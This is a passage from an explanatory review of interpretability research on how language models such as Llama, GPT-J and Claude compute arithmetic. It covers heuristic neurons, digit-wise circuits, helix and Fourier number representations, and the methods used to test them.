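# How language models reuse arithmetic and lookup features across unrelated contexts

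## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models produce text by repeatedly predicting the next short piece of it. Nobody programs arithmetic into them, but after enough training on text, a model will usually complete "36+59=" with "95". Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside such models, has begun to trace how this happens. Some of the components involved are also active outside sums. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that a component of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in October 2024, is active both on 36+59 and when the model completes the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The reference contains no plus sign, but its year, 1995, is 36 more than 1959, the year before the journal began.

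A language model might do arithmetic with a single calculation that it reuses in many contexts, as many programs on a computer call the same routine for adding. Or it might use many narrow rules, each good for certain numbers, that give the right answer only in combination. Experiments support both accounts, some of them on nearly identical models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) argues that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, uses the same small group of units to add plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes arithmetic in the closely related Llama3-8B as a "bag of heuristics". Which account does the evidence favour, and do the two conflict at all?

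Reuse matters partly for practical reasons. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) point out in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* that if a model handled every task with separate machinery, an explanation for each task would leave researchers no better off than having the whole unexplained model. Researchers also treat reuse as a clue to what kind of thing a model has learned. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) say a network has a world model if its computation passes through an internal representation of the state of the world that a simple function can recover. They contrast this with a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a table of move sequences, which it would be unhelpful to credit with a model of the game. A sum that a network computes once and uses in many later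 calculations looks more like the internal representation than the table, but this is an inference, since Li and colleagues don't include reuse in their definition.

### How a transformer processes a sum

Claude and Llama are transformers, the type of neural network used in nearly all current language models. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which may be words, fragments of words or single characters. Llama3-8B has a token for every whole number from 0 to 1,000, so "226 – 68 =" becomes four tokens: two operands (the numbers in the calculation), the operator and the equals sign.

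For each token the model keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, which it updates layer by layer. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer contains an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, and each of them takes the vector as it stands and adds something to it. Leaving aside a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as

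h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

where h is the vector that enters the layer. Since everything enters by addition, the vector at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus all the outputs so far. That matters for reuse. Once some component has added a sum to the residual stream, any later component at that position can draw on it, whatever the text was about. After the last layer the model turns the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token.

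Attention modules move information between tokens. Each module has several attention heads that work in parallel. In "226 – 68 =", a few heads copy information about the operands and the operator to the position of the equals sign, where the model has to predict the answer. The MLP processes each position separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, the MLP in each layer has about 14,000 neurons. A neuron responds to some pattern in the incoming vector with a number, called its activation. It then multiplies its fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the residual stream. For example, one neuron might fire when both operands are odd, and its vector might raise the scores of even answers.

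### Neurons, features and circuits

Most neurons have more than one function, so finding the neurons active in sums and looking for them elsewhere is not enough to show reuse. Neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several apparently unrelated things. Researchers attribute this partly to models representing more concepts than they have neurons. A neuron that fires on "36+59=" and again in a bibliography may be adding both times, or it may have two unrelated functions.

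Researchers look for features, which are directions in a model's activity, or units learned from it, that respond to one recognisable property, such as "this number ends in 6". Lindsey and colleagues get theirs by training a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute for the MLP layers with 30 million features, of which only a few are active at a time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes neurons and heads, which are parts of the architecture, from features, which are hypotheses about the variables a model uses. Barez and colleagues warn that many features extracted in this general way may have no causal role, and that a real one may be only one of several places where a model represents the same thing. The transcoder also reproduces the original imperfectly, so Lindsey and colleagues test their findings on the original model.

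A circuit is the subset of a model's parts that together carry out one task. The parts may be whole attention heads and MLP layers, single neurons, or features, and the choice of unit affects how much two tasks appear to share.

### Remainders as positions on a circle

Many of the experiments concern remainders. Dividing 14 by 12 leaves a remainder of 2, which mathematicians write as 14 mod 12 = 2, so the fourteenth month, counting from January, is February. The last digit of a whole number is its remainder after division by 10, and its remainder after division by 2 determines whether it is odd or even.

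Remainders repeat, so a circle represents them better than a line. If we divide a circle into ten steps of 36° and place each number n at n steps from the start, then 4, 14 and 24 all land at 144° because they all leave remainder 4 when divided by 10. For any period T, the number n sits at an angle of 2πn/T radians, and its coordinates are cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T). A model can store these coordinates along two directions of the residual stream, and such a pair of directions is called a Fourier feature.

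When the ten digits are spaced evenly around a circle, adding a number means rotating by its angle. For example, 6 is at 216° and 9 is at 324°, so adding them gives 540°. That is one full circle plus 180°, the position of 5, which is the last digit of 15. But 15 and 95 have the same position on this circle, so a model that represents numbers this way also needs other circles, or some measure of size, to tell them apart.

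### Ways of testing what a part does

Probing means training a small predictor, usually a linear one, to recover some property from a model's internal activity. For example, a probe might learn to predict the last digit of a+b from the vector at the equals sign. If it succeeds, the digit can be recovered from that vector, but the model may not use it, because the activity could merely accompany whatever produces the answer. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) places probing on the lowest rung of computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder. The rungs are association, intervention, and claims about what would have happened on one particular input, and evidence from one rung does not support claims on the next.

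To get beyond association, researchers have to change something inside the model. The bluntest way is ablation, which means switching a part off, by setting it to zero or to its average, and seeing what the model can no longer do. When Feucht and colleagues zeroed 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on addition fell from 95% to 24%. The model therefore needed those neurons, but the drop alone does not show what they compute. Removing any sizeable piece of a network does some damage, so *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares each ablation with the removal of a random set of parts of the same size. Ablation can also make an important part look unimportant, because other parts may make up for its loss.

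Activation patching replaces part of a model's activity on one prompt with activity recorded on another. Nikankin and colleagues record the model's activity on "21 + 17 =", then run "226 – 68 =" and replace the output of one head or MLP layer with the recording. If the answer moves from 158 towards 38, that head or layer carries information the answer depends on. The recording is activity of a kind the model produces on its own, while replacing the output with zeros may create activity it never would. But a whole layer's output contains many things at once, so we can't tell from a changed answer which of them mattered. Feucht and colleagues narrow this down by patching only a few directions at a time.

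In steering, the experimenter sets a model's internal activity by hand. For example, answering "What is four months after March?" requires computing 3+4=7, which gives July. Feucht and colleagues changed the Fourier features to encode 6 and expected the model to answer June. A successful result shows that these directions can control the output, but it is less certain that they do so in ordinary use. The researchers had to make the signal ten times as strong as normal, and they suggest that the features alone may not fully override later computation. Joshi and colleagues also note that a direction a probe reads accurately can fail to steer the model reliably.

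None of these interventions is reliable on its own, because an effect that appears under only one of them may be a side effect of the intervention itself. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of reasoning about chess, therefore uses six different interventions on the same internal states. Even convincing results cover only the prompts tested, and they do not establish that the part being studied is the model's only mechanism for the task.

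### What counts as reuse

Claims that a model "reuses" its addition machinery can rest on very different amounts of evidence. Four levels are worth keeping apart, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. Shared activity: the same part is active in both contexts, say in a sum and in a citation.
2. Shared effect: changing that part changes the output in both.
3. Shared units: the same individual neurons or features do the work in both, and not merely the same layer.
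4. Transfer: activity moved from one context into the other produces the answer that the calculation predicts.

Two tasks activating the same neurons is weak evidence that they share a feature, because many neurons are polysemantic. Finding that both tasks suffer when the same components are switched off is better evidence, but it can still mislead. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and multiple-choice science questions, in five models. When the circuits were made up of whole attention heads and MLP layers, switching off a task's own circuit reduced its accuracy by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than switching off another task's circuit, depending on how the components were chosen. Addition and science questions therefore appear to share a great deal, but this is probably because both need the same general-purpose layers. Of the 17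 components common to all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B, 14 were MLP layers, and one of the three attention heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. Addition did rely on some components more than the other tasks did. Removing those found in its circuit but not in another task's eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

When the parts were single neurons, the gap between a task's own circuit and other tasks' circuits rose to between 27 and 29 points, and circuits barely overlapped, except between two sets of questions from the same benchmark. Finding the same neurons at work in two tasks is therefore much more informative than finding the same layer. Attention heads fall somewhere in between. Merullo and colleagues found that two tasks, one about who receives an object in a story and one about the colour of an object in a list, shared 25 of the 32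 most important heads in GPT-2 Medium, an older and smaller model. They took this as a sign of a shared procedure. Li and Subramani object that such overlap could also come from parts that every task needs. The objection has less force here than for MLP layers, because Merullo and colleagues compared only attention heads and cite another published circuit that has essentially no heads in common with the story task. That circuit completes a sentence about a span of years with an end year later than the start year.

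Transfer tests the most specific prediction. If Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months by ordinary addition, then copying activity from "6+8=" into any question about months should make the model answer "February", because 14 mod 12 = 2. Copying activity from "six months after August" into a sum should produce 14. Parts that help with every task would not produce those particular answers. However, two separate calculations could represent their results in the same way, so a result copied from one would work in the other even though different neurons had produced it. Ruling this out also requires evidence of shared units. A failed transfer is harder to interpret, because the copied activity may be correct but the surrounding text may prevent later layers from using it.

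## Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

The most detailed evidence for narrow rules comes from Nikankin and colleagues, who traced simple sums through four open models down to single neurons. In a paper posted in October 2024 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, they asked whether language models have learned a general procedure for arithmetic, such as column addition, or have memorised sums from their training data. They found something in between, an unordered set of rules they call a "bag of heuristics". Each rule recognises some pattern in the numbers and slightly raises the scores of answers that fit it.

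The four models are Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. None had extra training on arithmetic. Llama3-8B, the main subject, gets 97% of additions right, 96% of subtractions, 92% of divisions (ignoring remainders) and 84% of multiplications. Pythia-6.9B gets only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right.

### From whole layers to 200 neurons

Every prompt has four tokens, as in "226 – 68 =", with operands between 0 and 300 and no worked examples. For each operator, the researchers used 100 prompts to find the circuit and another 100 to test it, and kept only prompts that the model answered correctly.

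They found the circuit by patching one attention head or MLP layer at a time. With r as the answer to the original prompt and r′ as the answer to the prompt that supplied the replacement activity, they scored the effect as

E = ½ [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ]

where P is a probability before the replacement and P\* the same probability after it. Suppose that patching one layer cuts the probability of 158 from 0.9 to 0.3 and raises that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.05. The score is then ½ (4 + 2) = 3.

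MLP layers had larger effects than attention heads. The first MLP layer mattered at the positions of the operands and the operator, while the middle and late ones mattered at the equals sign. Three heads were important for all four operators. The head in layer 2 copied information to the equals sign from the operator, the one in layer 15 from the second operand, and the one in layer 16 from the first. Addition, subtraction and division needed six heads each, and multiplication needed 20.

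To check that these parts were sufficient, the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activity over all the arithmetic prompts. They then computed the circuit's faithfulness,

F = (NL(circuit) − NL(nothing)) / (NL(whole model) − NL(nothing))

where NL is the score of the correct answer divided by the highest score of any token. A value of 1 means that the circuit supports the right answer as well as the whole model does, and a value of 0 means that it does no better than a model running entirely on averages. The mean over the four operators was 0.96. This does not mean that the circuit gets 96% of sums right, because the correct answer can score nearly as high as the top token and still lose to it.

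A linear probe could pick the answer out of 1,000 candidates only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 onwards. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the MLP layers from 16 to the end write the answer into the residual stream, so they patched the neurons in these layers one at a time. Very few had much effect. The circuit remained highly faithful when only the 200 most important neurons in each of these layers were left intact, about 1.5% of the total. This comes to 3,200 neurons per operator across the 16 layers.

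The 3,200 important neurons are not the same for all four operators. The paper reports that roughly 45% of each operator's important neurons are unique to it, so it treats the operators as four separate circuits at the level of neurons. However, the paper's appendix gives an average overlap of 54% between two operators, counted as the neurons in both sets divided by the neurons in either. Two sets of 3,200 with that overlap share about 2,240 neurons, or 70% of each set. The 45% therefore looks like the complement of the overlap, and the share of one operator's neurons that another lacks is closer to 30%. Even so, a neuron that matters for both addition and subtraction need not follow the same rule in both, and the researchers classified the neurons separately for each operator.

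### Operand plots and types of rule

To find out what a neuron responds to, Nikankin and colleagues plotted its activity on a grid, which can be called an operand plot. The first operand is on the vertical axis, the second is on the horizontal axis, and the colour of each cell shows how active the neuron is on that sum. For addition with operands from 0 to 300, the grid has about 90,000 cells. A rule about the first operand alone appears as horizontal bands or lines, and a rule about the second appears as vertical ones. A rule about the result appears as diagonal ones, because sums with the same result lie on the same diagonal.

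Many of the plots had patterns simple enough to put into words. Most fall into three families: a number lies in some range, leaves a certain remainder, or has certain digits in certain places. Each can apply to an operand or to the result. These examples are from Llama3-8B:

| Type of rule | Neuron | Active when | Shape on the plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operand range | Layer 16, no. 10226 (addition) | an operand is below 100 | broad bands along the axes |
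| Operand remainder | Layer 17, no. 1463 (addition) | operands leave 2 when divided by 5 | lines five apart |
| Operand digits | Layer 16, no. 360 (subtraction) | the second operand ends in 8 | vertical lines ten apart |
| Result range | Layer 24, no. 12439 (subtraction) | the result is between 150 and 180 | one diagonal band |
| Result remainder | Layer 29, no. 1647 (subtraction) | the result is divisible by 8 | diagonal lines eight apart |
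| Result digits | Layer 31, no. 2919 (addition) | the result has 6 as its tens digit | diagonal bands 100 apart |

Two other types are more specialised. Some neurons are active when the operands are equal, and one such neuron in subtraction most strongly supports "0". In division, some neurons support a small set of unrelated results, such as 1, 2, 7 and 8.

The operand plot covers only the input side of a neuron. To study the output side, the researchers applied the logit lens, which converts a vector from inside the model directly into token scores, to the fixed vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream. For the neuron in layer 29 that is active on multiples of 8, the ten highest-scoring number tokens are all multiples of 8, including 192, 384 and 288. The researchers call this a direct heuristic because the neuron's activity depends on both operands and its vector raises the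 scores of answers that fit the rule.

An indirect heuristic depends on one operand, and its vector often provides information for later layers without promoting plausible answers. The layer 17 neuron that responds to operands with remainder 2 when divided by 5 seems to be an example. Nine of its ten top tokens end in 2, including 542, 792 and 372. But if both operands have remainder 2, their sum has remainder 4 and can't end in 2, so the vector appears to mark a property of the operands.

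An automatic procedure then classified all the important neurons. For each neuron and each possible rule, it compared the sums that satisfy the rule with an equal number of sums on which the neuron was most active. For direct heuristics, it first multiplied the neuron's activity by the support its vector gives to the correct answer. A neuron counted as following a rule if at least 60% of the sums matched, and it could follow several rules. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operator followed at least one heuristic. The rest had plots without any clear pattern.

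The 91% depends on the threshold, which the researchers chose by inspecting errors by hand. A neuron can meet it even if two in five of the sums that activate it most break its supposed rule. The threshold is also much easier to reach for some rules than for others. About half of all sums have an even first operand, so a neuron that ignored parity would score around 0.5 on that rule. A neuron that ignored the last digit would score only about 0.1 on "the first operand ends in 8".

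### One subtraction, neuron by neuron

The prompt "226 – 68 =" shows how the rules are supposed to combine. In the first MLP layer, the model processes each number separately. Neuron 7101 in this layer responds to numbers above 100, so it is active on 226. Neuron 8969 is active on 68 because it responds to numbers that end in 8. Nikankin and colleagues think this layer enriches each number's vector with properties that later neurons can use. As with the later layers, about 1% of the layer's neurons are enough for high faithfulness.

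The attention heads in layers 15 and 16 then bring information about 68 and 226 to the equals sign. Neuron 360 in layer 16 is active there because the second operand ends in 8. The number tokens that its vector promotes most, including 369, 271 and 761, have no visible connection with 158, so the neuron is an indirect heuristic.

In layer 24, neuron 12439 is active because the result lies between 150 and 180. It supports every number in that range, including the right answer, 158, so the model needs other kinds of rule to single out 158. Suppose another neuron supports results ending in 8. Of the numbers from 150 to 180, only 158, 168 and 178 then have support from both neurons. A rule that supports a tens digit of 5 would put 158 ahead. The neuron for multiples of 8 should stay inactive, because 158 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 8. Each active neuron raises the score of 158 a little,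 and the model outputs 158 because it accumulates more support than any other number.

It is less clear how neuron 12439 can respond to the size of the difference. By layer 24, the residual stream must contain enough information to place 226 – 68 within a range of about 30. That information could come directly from the two operands or from calculations in earlier layers, and the neuron's operand plot looks the same either way. Other researchers interpret the remainder neurons as parts of a periodic code for numbers.

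### Removing the rules

The classification shows only which sums activate a neuron. Nikankin and colleagues ran two ablation experiments to test whether the neurons have the effects their labels imply.

In one experiment, the researchers set the activity of all the neurons for one heuristic at a time to zero. For each heuristic, they tested 100 sums that satisfied its rule and 100 that did not, all of which the model had originally answered correctly. Accuracy on the sums that satisfied the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and it generally fell less on the others. The neurons therefore matter most for the sums their rule covers, but the model still solves about two-thirds of those sums without them. The researchers give two reasons for this. A neuron may miss some of the sums its rule should cover, and the remaining rules still support the right answer.

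The other experiment switched off several heuristics at once. For each sum, the researchers identified all the heuristics that should apply, given the operands and the correct result, and switched off the neurons that matched them best. As a control, they switched off the same number of randomly chosen neurons whose heuristics did not apply. Switching off the relevant neurons reduced accuracy far more. The effect was clearest in the two Llama models and also appeared in Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

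This is good evidence that the labels pick out neurons the model needs for a particular sum, but weaker evidence that the model has no algorithm. The selection uses the correct answer, so when the answer is 158, it includes neurons that respond to answers in the 150s. If a model computed 158 with an algorithm and then used those neurons to turn the result into token scores, removing them would do similar damage.

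### Wrong answers and training history

If the model answers by adding up support from rules, it could get a sum wrong because too few rules apply or because the rules that apply support the right answer too weakly. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 sums that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more applicable heuristic neurons on average, so a shortage of rules does not explain the mistakes. Total support for the correct answer was only slightly lower for the wrong ones, so weak support may explain some of the mistakes, but the comparison does not show that it is the whole cause.

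The researchers also looked at how the rules develop during training. Pythia-6.9B suits this because its developers published checkpoints from many stages. The researchers analyzed checkpoints every 10,000 steps, from step 23,000, the earliest at which they judged the model's arithmetic good enough, to the last at step 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons took shape gradually. At each earlier checkpoint, the neurons that already had their final rules accounted on average for 79% of the total contribution of the heuristic neurons. Other rules also existed, but they mattered less and faded over time.

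At every checkpoint, switching off the 25 most relevant heuristic neurons per layer reduced accuracy on previously correct sums to nearly zero. In a summary of the work, Nikankin and colleagues argue that this makes a separate algorithmic mechanism unlikely. The result is evidence against the model replacing one mechanism with another during training, at least from step 23,000 on. But Pythia-6.9B is still weak at arithmetic at the end of training, and the experiment uses only the sums it gets right. Llama3-8B, which gets nearly all additions right, may have developed differently.

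### Rules for digits

Nikankin and colleagues name two limits of their study. First, people defined the types of rule by looking at plots, so the types may reflect what people find easy to recognise, and the neurons without a clear pattern may follow rules that nobody has thought of. Second, all four models read a number such as 226 as a single token. A model that reads and writes one digit at a time, as people do when they calculate on paper, might do arithmetic differently.

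Deng, Li and colleagues studied numbers split into digits and also concluded that models use shortcuts (*Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, 2024; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026). They trained Google's Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to multiply numbers of three to five digits, using between 6,480 and 64,800 examples. They put spaces between the digits so that each digit was a token.

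The models got the first and last digits of the answer right more than 95% of the time, but accuracy in the middle fell to about 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the number of input digits a shortcut needs for each position. The last digit of 27 × 38 depends only on 7 × 8 = 56, so it is 6. The leading digits of the inputs give a good estimate of the first digit, but not always the right one. For 93 × 47, they give 90 × 40 = 3,600, but the answer is 4,371. Middle digits have no such simple rule. In 48 × 39 = 1,872, the 7 depends on 8 × 3, on 4 × 9 and on the carry from 8 × 9. On their account, models first learn the rules that need few digits and move to more complicated ones only when training requires it.

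Deng and colleagues also trained Gemma and Llama on altered operations. Replacing a + b with a + b + 15 changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in both models, and multiplying every product by 8 changed it by at most 3.7 points. When the models had to give only the last digit of a sum, accuracy rose by 26.1 points for Gemma and 13.7 for Llama. They conclude that difficulty depends on how varied the possible answers are, and that models treat arithmetic as a mapping between symbols.

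These results are compatible with narrow rules, but an imperfect algorithm would likely produce them too. Middle digits involve the most partial products and carries, so a model that multiplied properly but made occasional mistakes would also do worst there, and a model that could really add would have little trouble adding 15 more. The experiments measured accuracy and did not examine neurons. They also tested what models learn from thousands of multiplication examples, which may differ from what models have already learned from ordinary training on text.

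In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) examined neurons and found more order than the word "bag" implies. They studied addition and subtraction of three-digit numbers in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B and OLMo 2 7B, which read such numbers as single tokens, and in Gemma 2 9B, which reads them digit by digit. They looked for neurons whose activity distinguishes the digit sums at one position. For example, a neuron that has similar activity on 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 may be responding to the 7 + 1 in the units place.

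The researchers then copied the activity of the neurons linked to the units digit from one sum into another. If these neurons control only the last digit, copying their activity from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should produce 573. In Llama3-8B, such swaps produced the predicted answer in 51% of cases for the units digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In Llama3-70B, the rates were between 15% and 33.5%. The other digits mostly stayed the same. The model therefore handles the three positions with largely separate groups of neurons, even though it reads and writes each number as one token.

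Baeumel and colleagues suggest that many of the heuristics are pieces of these groups. A rule about the result's remainder after division by 2 or 5 concerns its last digit, and a range such as 900 to 999 corresponds to a hundreds digit of 9. In a small inspection by eye of the 20 highest-ranking neurons per group and layer in Llama3-8B, they found a neuron for even results in the units group and one for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds group. But the groups are very large. On average, 60.3% of the neurons in each layer belonged to at least one group, while Nikankin and colleagues needed only 1.5% for high faithfulness.

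The main experiments excluded all sums with a carry, which separate digit circuits can't solve on their own. When the researchers copied the units activity from 347 + 415 into 347 + 231, the model's output shifted mostly towards 572, which has the new last digit but no carry into the tens. Some other part of the model must handle carries. The digit groups alone don't explain 226 – 68 either, because it needs borrowing in two places. Baeumel and colleagues also found much less overlap between addition and subtraction than the 54% from patching. Among the top 100 neurons per layer, the overlap was 19% for units, 9.2% for tens and 19.8% for hundreds. The two studies selected neurons by different criteria, so we can't tell from these figures how much circuitry the two operations share.

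### The same sums in code and stories

Nikankin and colleagues use only prompts that are bare arithmetic problems ending in an equals sign, varying just the numbers and the operator. The study therefore shows how narrow the rules are with respect to numbers, but it does not test whether the same neurons work in other contexts. A rule such as "the result is between 150 and 180" could apply only to problems in this notation, or wherever the model has to produce a number by subtracting.

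*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) begins to test this by giving three Llama models the same calculations as plain arithmetic, Python code and word problems. The format makes a large difference to accuracy. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, solved 21% of the multiplications as plain arithmetic, 48% as word problems and 73% as code. These gaps could mean that the model uses different neurons for each format, or that it uses the same neurons with varying success.

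Naganna and colleagues used patching to rank the neurons from layer 16 onwards for each of the three formats, then kept those that ranked high in all three. In Llama-3-8B, they used 784 of these shared neurons to classify the rules for addition. When they switched off the shared neurons, support for the correct answer fell quickly, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect. They also ran the reverse test, keeping only the shared neurons in these layers and replacing the rest with averages. For addition and subtraction, this preserved nearly all of the support once they kept 100 to 500 neurons per layer.

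They also took calculations that the model got right in code or a word problem but wrong as plain arithmetic, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85% in multiplication. Copying random neurons corrected almost none. The successful run used the same operands, so the copied activity may have contained the right answer. Still, the transfer could not have worked if late neurons represented answers differently in each format.

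The earlier steps may differ more between formats. *All for One* (2025) traces the route information takes in mental arithmetic, where the model answers without writing out steps. A few middle layers pass information from the other tokens to the last one, and the calculation happens only at that last token, in later layers. That matches where Nikankin and colleagues locate the heuristics. But according to Naganna and colleagues, this route fails on word problems and code, which seem to need additional parts to identify the operands. Their own experiments cover only MLP neurons at the final token, so they do not show whether the formats share the attention heads that deliver the operands.

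The shared neurons also do not keep exactly the same rules across formats. Naganna and colleagues classified each neuron in each of the three formats, using the original study's method and 60% threshold. In Llama-3-8B, only 30.6% of the neurons had an identical set of rule types in all three formats, averaged over the operators. The share was highest for addition, at 53.9%, compared with about 5% when the researchers randomly shuffled the labels. Partial agreement was much higher. Averaged over pairs of formats, 75% of the rule types that a neuron had in either format appeared in both. Some of the mismatch may come from the threshold, since a neuron that scores 0.61 on a rule in one format and 0.59 in another loses that label even though it has barely changed.

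## Numbers as a helix

Many of Nikankin and colleagues' rules concern remainders, so the neurons that implement them might be part of a more systematic code for numbers, based on circles. Four months after that work appeared, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argued for such a code in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied the GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B models used in the earlier work, along with Llama-3.1-8B. They concluded that all three represent a number as a kind of helix and add two numbers by rotating their helices.

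The experiments use all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama-3.1-8B gets 98.0% of them right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. Pythia did much worse in the earlier study, which used larger operands and gave no instructions. In these experiments, its prompts begin with "Output ONLY a number." Most of the analysis concerns GPT-J, because its MLP neurons have a simpler design than Llama's.

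### Fitting the helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on 360 consecutive numbers and recorded the residual stream after the first layer. They then applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a series of values down into waves. The strongest short waves had periods of 2, 5 and 10, which Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) had already reported in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. Numbers below 100 also lay roughly in order along one straight direction. To capture both patterns, Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed this formula for the vector of a number a:

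helix(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T_k), sin(2πa/T_k)]

With one period T, this describes an ordinary helix, which circles while advancing along a line. Kantamneni and Tegmark use four periods, 2, 5, 10 and 100, so each number has a position on each of four circles and on one shared line. They added 100 because its wave was strong and people write numbers in base 10. B(a) has nine entries, and the matrix C converts them into the 4,096 coordinates of GPT-J's residual stream. To find C, they first used principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce the recorded vectors to the 100 directions in which they vary most. They then fitted B(a) to the reduced vectors by linear regression and converted the result back to the full space.

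The researchers used patching to test whether GPT-J uses the helix. Suppose the prompt is "52+38=" and they replace the vector at 52 with the fitted helix's vector for 27. If the helix contains what the model needs, the model's score for the answer 65 should rise as much as it does when they copy in the model's real vector for 27. They averaged this rise over 100 pairs of prompts.

At the most effective layer, the real vector raised the score of the right answer by 8.34, and the helix raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. The four circles without the line raised it by 6.83, the real vector reduced to nine dimensions by PCA raised it by 6.13, and a ninth-degree polynomial raised it by 3.09. The PCA version is a demanding comparison because it has as many dimensions as the helix and keeps as much of the variation between numbers as nine dimensions can.

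Several checks support the result. The helix still beat PCA when the researchers fitted it to 80% of the numbers and patched in the other 20%. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect, so the formula can't fit just any data. Removing the helix directions from the residual stream did about as much damage as removing the whole vector.

### Adding on the circles

For 27 + 38, adding the angles on each circle gives:

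| Period | 27 | 38 | Sum of angles | What the position means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 540°, or 180° | the answer ends in 5 |
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | the answer is odd |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 360°, or 0° | the answer is divisible by 5 |
| 100 | 97.2° | 136.8° | 234° | the last two digits are 65 |

The other circles guard against small errors on the circle with period 100, where neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart and a slight error would turn 65 into 64 or 66. On the circle with period 2, both of those lie on the opposite side from 65. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* makes the same point about telling 17 from 16 and 18. The circle with period 5 rules out every number from 61 to 69 except 65, so the circle with period 100 only has to be roughly right.

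The answers in these experiments go up to 198, so the model also needs the line or some other measure of size to tell 65 from 165. The operands never exceed 99, which may explain why the circles did nearly as well without the line in the patching test.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the circles protect the model against noise. In a preliminary test, they fitted a straight line to GPT-J's vectors for the numbers from 0 to 99 and computed sums by adding the numbers' positions on the line. The line fitted very closely (R² = 0.997), but this method got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J gets more than 80%.

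### The Clock algorithm

The idea of adding by rotation comes from much smaller networks. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained transformers with a single layer to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They found that the network converts each operand into sines and cosines at five frequencies. For each frequency w, it then combines them according to two identities from trigonometry:

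cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, the network gives each possible answer c a score built from cos(w(a+b−c)) at the five frequencies. All five waves peak when c is the right answer and partly cancel otherwise. A formula of this kind explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved performance.

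Nanda and colleagues called the method Fourier multiplication. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that later researchers renamed it the Clock algorithm, and that a small network can learn a different mechanism if the training settings change. One alternative, called Pizza, also starts from circles but combines them differently.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J uses a version of the Clock algorithm with four steps:

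1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy these helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use them to build the helix of a+b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few heads, turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

The patching experiments described above support the first step. For the second, the researchers found that 20 of the model's attention heads accounted for 83.9% of the effect of all 448. Eleven of the 20 mainly output the helices of the operands, five output the helix of the sum, and four output a mixture.

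For the last two steps, the researchers compared the MLP outputs with helices for a, b and a+b. From layer 14 to layer 18, the a+b helix fit the outputs increasingly well, and these layers affected the answer mostly through later layers. From layer 19 on, the outputs affected the scores more directly. At some layers, the nine-term a+b helix fit the last token better than 27 PCA directions did.

They did not observe the rotation itself. They suspect that the MLPs use the same trigonometric identities as the small networks, but they could not isolate that calculation in GPT-J. This leaves a gap in the argument for the Clock algorithm. The helix of 65 would also appear at the last token if the model worked out 65 by some other method, such as adding up support from many rules, and then represented it in its usual code for numbers.

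The case is weaker for the other two models. In those models, Kantamneni and Tegmark treat the a+b helix as evidence for the whole algorithm, without tracing the steps through heads and neurons. The helix also explains less of the activity at the last token in Llama-3.1-8B. They think Llama's different MLP design may have led it to learn additional methods.

### One code for several operations

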